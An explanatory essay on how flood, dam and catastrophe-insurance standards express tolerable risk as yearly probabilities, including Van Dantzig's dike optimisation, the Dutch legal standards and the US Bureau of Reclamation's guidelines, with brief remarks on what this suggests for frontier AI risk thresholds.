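# Return-period standards for floods, dams and catastrophe insurance, and what they suggest for AI risk thresholds

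## What a return period says and does not say

Flood engineers, dam owners and insurers decide in advance how rare a catastrophe they must be able to withstand, and express this as a yearly probability. For decades, the Netherlands required the sea defences of its western provinces to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any one year. Insurers in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Such a number lets regulators check a dike or a balance sheet against the rule, and lets the public debate whether the rule is strict enough. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also publish policies on catastrophic risk, but they mostly set their limits in other terms. Whether they could state the yearly chance of disaster they accept, as a dam owner does, depends partly on what such a number means, and engineers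 and insurers use it to mean several things.

The AI companies' policies are called frontier AI safety frameworks. Each one sets out which dangers a developer tests its models for and what it will do when they appear. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The safeguards range from tighter security against theft of the model to halting its release or development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework. Companies revise their frameworks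 often. Anthropic's first appeared in September 2023 and is listed at version 3.4 in METR's *Published company policies*.

### Yearly chances and longer periods

The basic quantity in flood and insurance standards is the annual exceedance probability, the chance that the water, the loss or the harm goes above a given level at least once in a year. The return period is one divided by that probability, so a flood level with an annual exceedance probability of 1% has a return period of 100 years and is called the "100-year flood". A year with three floods above the level counts the same as a year with one. This hardly matters for rare events. If floods above the level arrive at random, the chance of at least one in a given year is 0.995% when they average one per century, but only 63% when they average one per year.

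A 100-year flood happens once every 100 years on average over the long run, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. A thousand years of records should contain about ten such floods, some 15 years apart or less and others 150 years or more. Over 98 years on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between 10-year floods ranged from 4 to 28 years. Many people think that a 100-year flood comes exactly once a century, and that after one the next must be a long way off, but the chance is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. In any particular century, there is a 37% chance of no 100-year flood, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. USGS and other agencies now encourage people to speak of the annual exceedance probability instead of the return period.

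Small yearly chances add up. If *p* is the annual exceedance probability, the chance of getting through one year without an exceedance is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is that figure multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one exceedance in *n* years is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A house at the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99^30). Over a century, a dike has about a 1% chance of facing its 1-in-10,000-year water level (1 − 0.9999^100). An insurer with just enough capital for a 1-in-200 year has a 4.9% chance of a worse year within a decade (1 − 0.995^10).

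The formula holds only if the chance of a flood stays the same from year to year and each year's outcome is independent of the others. The formula also applies across places. If a hundred rivers are far enough apart to flood independently, there is a 63% chance in any given year that at least one has its 100-year flood, which is why news of such floods is so common.

A probability means little without the period it refers to. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection makes this point in *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017) to Dutch engineers, who have to work with two conventions. Dutch flood law limits the chance of flooding in each year and doesn't allow averaging over longer periods. European building codes use periods such as 50 years, within which the yearly chance may vary considerably. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 over 50 years averages roughly 1 in 500,000 a year, so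 confusing the two conventions gives an error of a factor of 50.

The level that goes with a given probability is also an estimate. For the 100-year flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90% sure that the water would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet.

### Load, failure and harm

A yearly probability can describe a load (the water rises above a stated level), a failure (the dike stops holding back the water) or harm (people die or lose property). These probabilities can differ by large factors at the same site. TAW's *From probability of exceedance to probability of flooding*, a letter from the Dutch government's technical advisory committee on flood defences, distinguishes the first two. An exceedance frequency is how often the water rises above a level that one section of dike should withstand, while a flood probability is the chance that a whole area floods because one or more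 of its defences fail.

A dike's design level is the water level that the rules require it to withstand. If that level has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, the dike's yearly chance of failing is also 1 in 10,000 only if it holds at every lower level and fails at every higher one. Real dikes can fail well below the design level because water seeps underneath and washes out the sand, a slope slides, or someone fails to close a lock gate. A dike may well survive a flood above the design level, too, because engineers leave a margin. Dutch guidelines put the crest at least half a metre above the design level, according to the Directorate-General for Public Works and Water Management's *Flood Risks and Safety in the Netherlands (Floris)* (2005).

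Two invented dikes with the same design level show how much this matters. One has a seepage problem and the other does not.

| Highest water of the year | Chance of such a year | Leaky dike fails in | Sound dike fails in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 1-in-100 level | 99% | no such years | no such years |
| Between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-10,000 levels | 0.99% | 2% of such years | 0.1% of such years |
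| Above the 1-in-10,000 level | 0.01% | 50% of such years | 50% of such years |
| **Yearly chance of failure** | | **about 1 in 4,000** | **about 1 in 17,000** |

The bottom row gives the annualised failure probability, which is the yearly chance that the structure fails, as distinct from the chance that the water exceeds some level. We calculate it by multiplying the chance of each kind of year by the chance that the dike fails in it, then adding the results. For the leaky dike, that is 0.0099 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.000248. About four-fifths of this figure comes from years in which the water never reaches the design level.

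The length of a dike also affects its chance of failing, because it protects an area only if every stretch holds. If ten stretches each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 1,000. In practice the failures are partly correlated, because a storm raises the water against all the stretches together but the soil beneath them varies. The true figure therefore lies somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

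After the flood of 1953, the Delta Commission, which drew up the Netherlands' new defences, calculated that a yearly flood probability of 1 in 125,000 would be appropriate for South Holland, the province of Rotterdam and The Hague. The mathematics of the time could not account for all the ways a dike can fail, so the standard became a water level with an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000, and safety margins in the design were meant to reduce the flood probability further. Half a century later, the Directorate-General estimated the flood probability itself at 1 in 2,500 a year. In the 16 areas it studied, seepage under the dikes or failure to close locks in time was often a greater threat than high water. Almost all the lock problems came from closing procedures that were poorly documented or too little practised, which is cheap to fix.

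The Directorate-General called its figures indicative, and they were probably too high. They left out emergency work with sandbags, and missing knowledge raised the calculated risk. For one structure, the calculated chance of failure could drop from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000 if the soil underneath turned out to be favourable. Two flood-risk researchers, Kolen and Nicolai, argue that the method now used in the Netherlands still overstates the probability of flooding, partly because it neglects emergency measures and its definition of failure does not cover the whole process by which a dike gives way. The gap between 1 in 125,000 and 1 in 2,500 therefore came partly from real weakness and partly from missing knowledge, which the calculation could not fully separate, so it does not show that the dikes were fifty times weaker than the Commission intended.

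The Expertise Network openly treats a flood probability as a degree of belief based on what engineers know. It gives the example of a new dam. Once the reservoir has filled and the dam has held, engineers judge a breach much less likely, although nothing about the dam has changed.

Between failure and harm there is another gap. The Boerengat lock near Rotterdam had a calculated failure probability of 1 in 300 a year, but a second dike stands behind it, and the chance of both failing together came out at 1 in 48,000. When an area does flood, the number of deaths depends on how fast the water rises and who has left. Dutch engineers calculate the individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies in a flood, as:

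individual risk = probability of flooding × mortality × (1 − share of people evacuated)

Mortality, the chance that someone caught in the flood dies, has historically been around 1%. With a flood probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and no evacuation, the individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. In a small, deep polder that fills quickly, mortality can reach 10%, which raises the individual risk to 1 in 10,000 for the same flood probability. If nine in ten people evacuate beforehand, the risk falls back to 1 in 100,000. An AI risk threshold of "1 in 10,000 a year" would be just as incomplete unless it specified whether it covers attempts to misuse a model, failures of the safeguards, or deaths.

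### The exceedance curve

Floods also vary in how much harm they cause. The Directorate-General estimated that a flood in South Holland would cause about €6 billion in damage on average, but almost €300 billion if the whole area filled with water. Its scenarios ranged from 30 to 6,100 casualties. An exceedance curve shows this range, which a single flood probability cannot, by plotting each level of loss against the yearly chance of exceeding it.

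*Broker Overview* (Darr, Kaminski and Waller, 2026) is a set of teaching slides from Guy Carpenter, a broker of reinsurance (the insurance that insurers themselves buy). It gives a typical example in a table of one insurance company's losses, in millions of dollars.

| Annual exceedance probability | Return period (years) | Occurrence loss | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 5 |
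| 5% | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| 2% | 50 | 85 | 87 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 202 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 300 | 310 |
| 0.4% | 250 | 500 | 520 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 600 | 610 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 910 |

The occurrence loss is the cost of the largest single event in a year, and the aggregate loss is the cost of all the year's events together. This company has a 1% chance each year of a single event that costs it $200 million or more, and a 0.4% chance that its losses for the whole year reach $520 million. Its average annual loss is $9 million. That average is the area under the aggregate curve, and a rough sum over the eight rows already gives nearly $8 million of it. (Hydrologists and insurers both use the initials AEP, the former for annual exceedance probability and the latter for aggregate exceedance probability, so the same three letters can stand for different things in a flood study and an insurer's report.)

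*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017), a paper for actuaries, illustrates the difference between the two loss columns with an invented four-year record. The first year has one loss of 100, the second has none, the third has two losses, of 500 and 300, and the fourth has one of 100. The largest events by year are 100, 0, 500 and 100, and the yearly totals are 100, 0, 800 and 100. The two series differ only in the third year, and the two curves would be identical if no year had more than one event. In the Guy Carpenter figures, the aggregate loss is two-thirds larger than the occurrence loss at the 10-year level but only about 1% larger at the 1,000-year level, where a single disaster accounts for nearly all of the damage. If a hazard arrives as a run of medium-sized incidents, a limit on the largest single event would miss most of the harm.

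Insurers often call the loss at a chosen return period the "probable maximum loss". The name is misleading because larger losses are possible, and Homer and Li warn that people also use the term loosely for any large loss. A standard that sets one return period covers only one point on the curve and does not limit the losses beyond it. If the company in the table held $310 million, enough for its 200-year aggregate loss, it would be $210 million short in the 250-year case and $600 million short in the 1,000-year case. Another company could have the same 200-year loss, and so pass the same test, but face far larger losses at longer return periods.

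## How flood standards are chosen

Setting a flood standard means choosing which point on the exceedance curve to protect against. In the United States, officials chose the flood with a 1% chance each year, largely because other agencies already used it. In the Netherlands, a mathematician calculated how high the dikes should be by weighing the cost of building them against the losses they would prevent. Anyone can check the Dutch calculation and see which assumptions most affect the result, but several of those assumptions were political choices, and the standard written into law was a different number.

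### The American 1% flood

Until the 1950s, American flood standards applied only to dams, levees and other flood-control works. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, designed for the "maximum probable flood", and the US Army Corps of Engineers for the "standard project flood". When the two agencies began advising towns on where and how to build, they wanted a level of risk that suited planning rules and meant something to residents. At first they used the largest flood on record, but its size depended mostly on luck, and a town that happened not to have had a large flood would get a low standard. Michael Robinson of the Federal Emergency Management Agency tells this history in the ASFPM Foundation's *Reducing Flood Losses* (2004), a collection of papers by flood experts.

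In 1953 the Tennessee Valley Authority switched to a "regional flood", roughly a 50-year flood or rarer. The Corps chose a level close to the 100-year flood after a 1960 law gave it an advisory role. By the early 1960s both agencies had agreed on the 100-year flood, and most of the few states with their own programmes did the same. Connecticut used five to seven times the average annual flood, which ranged from a 35-year to a 150-year flood, depending on the river.

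Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, and the department in charge of it asked a group of experts to recommend a standard. They chose the 100-year flood, partly because some agencies already used it. They also considered it a reasonable middle level, likely enough to be worth protecting against and large enough to alert planners and owners to the effects of even greater floods. According to USGS's *100-Year flood*, the government saw it as a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. These reasons rest on precedent and compromise, not on any estimate of what the rule would cost or how much damage it would prevent.

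The 1% standard is still in use. Towns that join the programme must require new buildings to stand at or above the 1% flood level, and owners in the 1% floodplain with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance. Congress affirmed the standard in 1974, as the National Academies' *Treatment of Levees Within the National Flood Insurance Program* recounts. By then officials had also begun to remove land behind levees from the regulated zone if the levees gave 100-year protection, even though a rarer flood could still put that land under water. They often did so without inspecting the levee, because the federal government had built it or because it had held in a large flood.

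A presidential task force concluded in 1983 that no alternative to the 1% standard was better and that nothing justified the expense of switching. But Gilbert White, the most influential American expert on floodplains, said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' interview *Gilbert F. White* that he wanted towns to write their rules as part of a plan for the whole floodplain, instead of just having to meet "a relatively simple requirement". By 2004, the ASFPM Foundation could find no serious attempt to evaluate the standard in about 35 years of use, while flood losses had climbed to an average of $6 billion a year. The losses alone don't show whether 1% is the wrong number, because they also depend on how much people build near rivers and how well towns enforce the rules.

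### Van Dantzig's model

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. It killed more than 1,800 people, flooded over 150,000 hectares and caused losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders, about a tenth of the country's yearly output.

Dutch engineers traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood seen at the site. In 1939 one of them, P. J. Wemelsfelder, plotted 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam. He found that the chance of exceeding a given level fell by a constant factor with each extra centimetre, with no sign of a maximum. This meant a dike of any height would leave some chance of a flood. The Delta Commission asked David van Dantzig, a mathematician in Amsterdam, how high the dikes should be.

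*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) finds the dike height at which the cost of the dike plus the cost of future floods is lowest. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, part of an engineering textbook, gives a simplified version with the Commission's figures.

Raising a dike from its present height *h*₀ to a new height *h* costs a fixed sum *I*₀ to get started, plus *k* guilders for each metre:

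building cost = *I*₀ + *k*(*h* − *h*₀)

The model assumes that the dike holds as long as the water stays below its top, and that everything behind it is lost if the water rises higher. The yearly chance of a flood is then the annual exceedance probability of the dike's height, which falls exponentially:

*p* = e^(−(*h* − *A*)/*B*)

*A* and *B* come from the tide records. *B* is the scale of the distribution, and raising the dike by *B* metres divides the probability by about 2.7.

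If a flood does damage *D*, the expected loss in any one year is *pD*. Later losses count for less, because money set aside today earns interest in the meantime. At a discount rate *r*, a loss of *pD* every year for ever is equivalent to a single sum of *pD*/*r* today. Van Dantzig set *r* at the interest rate minus the rate at which wealth grows, since growth makes later floods more expensive. The total to minimise is:

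total cost = *I*₀ + *k*(*h* − *h*₀) + *pD*/*r*

One more metre of dike adds *k* to the building cost. It also reduces the expected losses, at a rate of *pD*/(*Br*) per metre. While the dike is low, the saving is much larger than the cost, but it shrinks as *p* falls. Total cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the optimal yearly flood probability:

*p*\* = *k* × *B* × *r* / *D*

The more damage a flood would do, the smaller the chance worth accepting. The more expensive the dike, the larger that chance.

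The Commission applied this to Central Holland, the low-lying area that includes Rotterdam, The Hague and much of Amsterdam.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Damage from a flood, *D* | 24.2 billion guilders |
| Cost of each extra metre of dike, *k* | 40.1 million guilders |
| Fixed cost, *I*₀ | 110 million guilders |
| Discount rate, *r* | 1.5% a year |
| Scale of the water levels, *B* | 0.33 metres |
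| Starting point of the distribution, *A* | 1.96 metres |
| Existing height, *h*₀ | 3.25 metres |

The optimal flood probability is 40.1 million × 0.33 × 0.015 / 24.2 billion, or about 0.000008 a year, which is the Commission's 1 in 125,000. The matching height is 5.83 metres. Raising the dikes that far would cost about 213 million guilders and cut the present value of expected flood losses from 32 billion guilders to 13 million.

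The optimal dike height is much less sensitive to the inputs than the optimal flood probability. If the damage were ten times larger, the optimal probability would be ten times smaller, but the dike would need to be only 76 centimetres higher, at a cost of about 30 million guilders. An engineer can therefore use rough inputs to estimate how high to build, even when the probability for that height could be several times too high or too low.

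Van Dantzig devoted a section to "the doubtful constants" and used cautious values for them. Using the worst realistic value for every constant gave a height of 6.73 metres. He considered this too pessimistic and settled on about 6 metres. He was also uneasy that the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one rather arbitrary moment.

Human lives were even harder to value. Van Dantzig considered doubling the material losses to allow for them. For the 1953 flood, this would have put about a million guilders on each life lost (his paper gives 100,000, but his own totals work out to about a million), which he thought was far more than anyone could accept as a general norm. Any sum that seemed acceptable would have raised the dikes by a barely noticeable amount, which he thought made no sense either. He concluded that the authorities, rather than scientists,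 should choose a multiplier to cover both the deaths and the disorder that a flood brings.

If a flood took so much land that the survivors lacked the means to reclaim it, the loss would jump sharply, and in the extreme case the country could no longer exist. Calculating an expected loss requires the probability and cost of such a flood, and van Dantzig thought it hardly possible to estimate either.

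### From 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 10,000

In 1958 the government set the design level at Hook of Holland at 5 metres, a level that water has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006), a study for the Dutch government's economic research bureau, says Van Dantzig was greatly disappointed. The Commission had guessed that its safety margins would make floods 12.5 times less likely than water above the design level, which is exactly the ratio between 1 in 125,000 and 1 in 10,000.

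By the textbook's figures, stopping at 5 metres saved about 33 million guilders in construction. But if the dikes failed as soon as the water passed the design level, it would also leave expected losses of 161 million guilders instead of 13 million. Later studies found that many dikes were weaker than even this assumption implies. According to TU Delft, river dikes designed for a 1-in-1,250 water level often had a calculated failure probability of around 1 in 100 a year. Such calculations tend to overstate the danger, but they would have to overstate it more than tenfold for the true probability to be as low as 1 in 1,250, and the Commission had assumed the dikes were safer than that.

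Accounts differ on how much van Dantzig's model influenced the law. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) presents the 1-in-10,000 standard as the outcome of the cost-benefit analysis. Eijgenraam calls the calculation one of the arguments for the figure, but not the most important.

The other Dutch standards were based on less calculation. Kind explains that the Commission set standards for the rest of the coast by comparing each area's potential damage with Central Holland's, ignoring the cost of building the dikes. For the Rhine and Meuse, a committee in 1993 considered only 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because it wanted to limit the harm dike works did to the landscape. Most of the standards that became law in 1996 were therefore also conventions, although one had started from a calculation.

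### When the wealth behind the dike grows

In Van Dantzig's plan, each round of dike work returned the flood probability to the same value. The first heightening allowed for all future growth in wealth, and later ones, every 75 years, only restored the height lost to sinking land and a rising sea. Eijgenraam pointed out that this is inconsistent, because more wealth would be at stake by the start of the second period, and applying the same formula then would give a higher dike than the plan provided.

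He showed that the expected yearly loss, *pD*, should stay within fixed limits, where *p* is the yearly chance of a flood and *D* is the damage it would cause. The loss rises as wealth grows and the water rises. When it reaches the upper limit, the dike should be raised enough to bring the loss down to the lower limit, and the cycle repeats. The upper limit is the point at which the yearly saving from a higher dike equals a year's interest on the cost of building it. Until then, it's cheaper to wait. If each project has a high fixed cost, it's cheaper to build in larger and less frequent steps. Because *D* keeps growing while the limits stay the same, *p* has to fall over time.

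Eijgenraam recalculated the Central Holland case with van Dantzig's cautious inputs. With these inputs, wealth grows by 2% a year and the water level rises by a centimetre a year relative to the dike, so the expected loss grows by 4.6% a year.

| | Van Dantzig's formula | Eijgenraam's formula |
|---|---|---|
| First heightening, in 1953 | 244 cm | 236 cm |
| Later heightenings | 75 cm every 75 years | 129 cm every 73 years |
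| Flood probability just after the first heightening | 1 in 151,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Highest acceptable probability in 1953 | 1 in 21,500 | 1 in 4,150 |

The correction hardly changes the first heightening, but it makes the later ones much larger. After 73 years of 2% growth, the dikes protect 4.3 times as much wealth. The highest acceptable probability therefore falls from 1 in 4,150 to about 1 in 18,000 by the time the next heightening is due.

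The economy grew faster than van Dantzig had assumed, and the sea rose more slowly. These errors almost cancelled out, so using the actual growth rates gives nearly the same results. Eijgenraam concluded that the legal standard for Central Holland looked very low and needed recalculating with current data.

Eijgenraam's model depends heavily on the discount rate. An area with an optimal flood probability of 1 in 3,500 at a rate of 4% would have one of 1 in 2,000 at 7%. Each new layer of dike also costs more than the last, and Eijgenraam thought the government should seriously consider abandoning an area if those costs grow faster than the wealth in it.

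### Kind's recalculation

Kind, an economist at the research institute Deltares, applied an extended version of this model to the whole country. He used more than 600 flood scenarios and valued each death at about €7 million, based on surveys of what households would pay to reduce their risk. For example, if someone would pay €9 a year to cut their yearly chance of dying from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the implied value of a life is €9 divided by the reduction in risk, or €1 million. Deaths, injuries, distress and other intangible harm made up about 30% of the total damage.

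Three areas show how the results depend on both damage and cost.

| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times less likely | Optimal flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe, between the big rivers | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen, a small area on the IJssel | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |

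The Betuwe has nearly as much to lose as the Rotterdam area, but its standard is lower because its long dikes make protection expensive. Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose, but its standard is high because it is cheap to protect. Across all areas, the optimal return period was roughly 38 times the ratio of flood damage to the cost of a tenfold reduction in flood probability. At Kind's discount rate of 5.5%, Van Dantzig's formula gives almost the same rule, with a multiplier of 42 (the natural logarithm of 10 divided by 0.055).

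Kind concluded that the standards along the Rhine and Meuse were too low, while many on the coast were relatively high. In 2008 a second Delta Committee had recommended, without a cost-benefit analysis, making all the standards at least ten times stricter. Kind's results did not support this. The comparison is imperfect because his optimal standards are probabilities of flooding, whereas the legal standards of the time were probabilities that the water would exceed a given level. He estimated that actual flood probabilities were two to five times higher than the legal figures, which makes stronger river dikes more urgent and the coastal standards less generous than they look.

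He also tested the results by drawing the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times. For a typical area with an optimum of 1 in 2,000, the 80% confidence interval ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of areas was more reliable than the numbers. Even for floods, with a century of water-level records and well-known building costs, a calculated standard is accurate only to within a factor of a few.

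### The Dutch standards since 2017

New legal standards that took effect on 1 January 2017 limit the yearly probability of flooding, whereas the old ones specified a water level. A flood counts if it causes deaths or substantial economic damage. In practice, engineers ignore water that stays below an average depth of 20 centimetres across a postcode area. The government set the standard for each section of dike using the strictest of three criteria.

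One criterion is that nobody behind the main defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains how the government's technical advisers had arrived at such a figure. They started from the risk that young men run in traffic, about 1 in 10,000 a year, and adjusted it for how far people choose a danger and benefit from it. Mountain climbers accept 100 times the traffic risk. For floods, the advisers proposed a limit of one tenth of the traffic risk, because people do not choose the danger but do benefit from living in a prosperous delta. For a nearby factory that brings residents no benefit, they proposed 1 in 1,000,000. The method assumes that accident statistics show what society finds acceptable, though people may also put up with a risk because they don't know about it or cannot avoid it.

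Engineers find the flood probability that this limit permits by dividing the limit by the mortality and by the share of people who stay behind. In a deep polder where a flood would kill 10% of those present and 35% of people can leave in time, the permitted probability is about 1 in 6,500 a year. The neighbourhood most at risk sets the requirement for the whole section. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, this criterion determines the standard for about a third of sections.

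If a cost-benefit analysis gives a lower probability, that probability applies instead. The official analysis valued a death at €6.7 million and calculated the optimum for the year 2050.

The remaining criterion is societal risk, the chance that many people die at once. Engineers often set a limit that tightens faster than the death toll grows. In an example for the Netherlands, TU Delft caps the yearly chance of a flood with *N* or more deaths in any one area at 0.11/*N*², so ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The cap for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 9 million, and societal risk would set the standard in every area where many people could die. The government was less strict. Its advisers judged the national total acceptable with the other two criteria applied, at a chance of about 1 in 100,000 a year of a flood that kills 10,000 or more. Societal risk led to tighter standards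 for only six sections, all in the south-west.

The resulting limits vary widely. The Expertise Network's map of them has classes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Shortly before the law took effect, *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment* (Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp, 2016) gave a narrower range of 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000. Storm surge barriers also have a limit on how often they may fail to close, stated per attempt instead of per year.

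Each section has two legal values. The limit value is the highest flood probability the law allows. The signal value is stricter and serves as an early warning. When a section's flood probability rises above it, the minister must be told and the section can qualify for a reinforcement subsidy. The signal value comes from a probability in the middle of Eijgenraam's cycle. Kind calculated that a dike that passes this point has about 20 years before it reaches the highest acceptable probability, roughly how long the Dutch take to plan and carry out a large dike project.

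### Dividing the total

The law applies to 234 sections, from 0.2 to 47 kilometres long. To check one, an engineer needs to know how strong the dike must be at a particular spot, and which causes of failure it must withstand. When the standards came in, no method could calculate the probability of every way a section might fail and combine them into a single figure. Engineers therefore divide the permitted probability among the causes of failure. The Expertise Network gives the standard division for dikes away from the sandy coast.

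| Cause of failure | Share of the permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Water flowing or washing over the top | 24% |
| Seepage that carries away sand from under the dike | 24% |
| Damage to the dike's outer layer, and erosion | 10% |
| A slope sliding | 4% |
| A lock or gate failing to close | 4% |
| Seepage around a lock or other structure | 2% |
| A lock or other structure breaking | 2% |
| Everything else | 30% |

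Suppose a dike section's chance of failing is limited to 1 in 3,000 a year. Seepage under the dike may account for 24% of that, or 1 in 12,500. If the soil varies so much that the section behaves like ten independent stretches, each stretch has to meet a limit of 1 in 125,000. Water flowing over the top may also account for 1 in 12,500, but the engineer hardly needs to divide that figure among the stretches because high water threatens them all at once.

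Engineers can change the shares as long as they add up to no more than 100%. Where sliding slopes are expensive to prevent, for example, they can give sliding a larger share and give a smaller one to something cheaper to fix. Doubling or halving a share barely alters the dimensions of the dike, so a share of 24% has practically the same effect as anything between 10% and 50%.

The division by length also makes the old and new standards hard to compare. Central Holland had a standard of 1 in 10,000, and its sections now have limits between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000. The new rules are probably stricter in practice for almost all sections, although some of the limits look weaker, mainly because the rules take the length of the dike into account.

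### Progress towards 2050

All the main defences must meet the standards by 2050, and most do not yet. The work may involve about 2,000 kilometres of dike and more than 400 locks, pumping stations and other structures. According to the Delta Programme, the national flood-protection programme, the water authorities have so far strengthened or declared safe 219 kilometres of dike and 138 structures. They plan another 887 kilometres for 2025–2036, which would leave roughly 900 for the last 14 years. About 80% of the 9 million people behind the main defences had the minimum level of protection in 2020, and the programme's forecast for 2029 is only 82%.

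The authorities have a limited budget, so they have to decide which dikes to strengthen first. They originally ranked projects by flood probability times damage. According to Jorissen and colleagues, they then switched to ranking them by the ratio between a section's actual flood probability and its new standard. In the worst group of sections, flooding was at least 90 times more likely than the standard allows.

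## How dam owners decide what chance of failure is tolerable

Unlike a dike, which holds back water that would otherwise reach the land, a dam stores water above people who might have been safe without it, so its owner creates much of the danger. For most of the twentieth century, American engineers sorted dams by how much harm a failure would do and designed the most dangerous ones for the largest flood they thought possible, without calculating how likely a failure was. Since the 1990s, several large owners and regulators have estimated each dam's yearly chance of failing and the number of deaths that would follow, and compared the results with published guidelines. A dam can stay in service even if its risk exceeds the guidelines, and an owner may have to spend money on a dam whose risk is well below them.

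### Hazard classes and the probable maximum flood

Under the older method, a dam's class depends on the consequences of failure, not on the dam's condition. The American classes are high, significant and low hazard, and the failure of a high-hazard dam would probably kill someone. The class determines how large a flood the dam must pass safely. For dams whose failure would do the most harm, this can be the probable maximum flood, the largest that engineers judge reasonably possible at the site.

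Engineers work out that flood mainly from the "probable maximum precipitation", traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and duration. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) describes how engineers estimate it. They start with a catalogue of extreme storms, select those that could have happened over the site, and scale up the rainfall to allow for wetter air. If a storm dropped 500 mm of rain when the air held 50 mm of water, and the air there could hold at most 65 mm, they multiply the rainfall by 1.3 to get 650 mm. In mountains they also adjust for the terrain. Finally, they calculate how the rain would run off the land and how fast it would reach the dam.

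The storm catalogue is patchy. One of its most important storms dropped 780 mm in four and a half hours on Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942. The area had no conventional rain gauges, and the record measurement came from a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on engineers' judgement of how far from Smethport such a storm could occur.

The probable maximum flood has no stated probability because it is meant to be the largest flood possible. But the National Academies found no compelling evidence that rainfall has an upper limit, and storms have exceeded the estimates of maximum rainfall. Rough assessments put the annual probability of exceeding those estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. Two dams that meet the same standard could therefore differ a thousandfold in their chance of facing a storm larger than the one their engineers planned for.

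The Academies recommended redefining the probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. They expect that within about a decade detailed climate models will be able to simulate enough storms to estimate it. They left federal and state agencies to choose the probability, because that choice depends on how much risk society will accept, but they warned against 1 in 10,000. The country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so at that level about two a year would be exposed to catastrophic failure. As with dikes, the chance of exceeding the design level is only a rough guide to the chance of failure.

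Federal law already requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to develop a plan to update the estimates within six years of the Academies' report and at least every ten years after that, according to the provision published by FindLaw.

The older method has two other weaknesses that a better flood estimate would not fix. It treats a dam that might kill two people the same way as one that might kill several thousand. It also does little to address failures from causes other than floods. Teton Dam in Idaho, built by the federal Bureau of Reclamation, failed in 1976. The Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) traces the danger to a late design change. To reduce the grout needed to seal the fractured rock under the dam, engineers dug out the worst of the rock and replaced it with compacted soil. This put soil that water could wash away directly against open cracks,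 a weakness that a larger spillway would not have removed.

### Where 1 in 10,000 came from

The Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could endanger people. It began using numerical risk analysis in the mid-1990s and issued its first interim guidelines in April 1997, covering both the chance of failure and the expected loss of life. The bureau's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation’s Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) gives three main reasons for setting the guideline for the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 a year.

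One was that other organisations used the same figure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its work on nuclear power stations, had set a limit on the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. Dam organisations in Australia and Canada adopted the public limit for existing dams, and the Australians set a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for new dams. Most of these organisations were building on the same British work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the figure independently.

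Reclamation also looked at its own record. When Teton Dam failed, Reclamation's dams had been in operation for a combined total of about 10,300 years, so one failure gave a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. Reclamation wanted a lower rate than that. But a single failure is thin evidence, statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000 a year. Studies of American dams in the 1980s had more data and found overall rates of 1.4 to 2.6 failures per 10,000 dam-years. Two studies in 1998 found about 0.8 failures per 10,000 dam-years for dams that had survived their first five years.

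The third reason was that 1 in 10,000 is small compared with a person's chance of dying from all other causes. Reclamation also weighed the cost of lowering the risk further, which rises steeply with each tenfold reduction.

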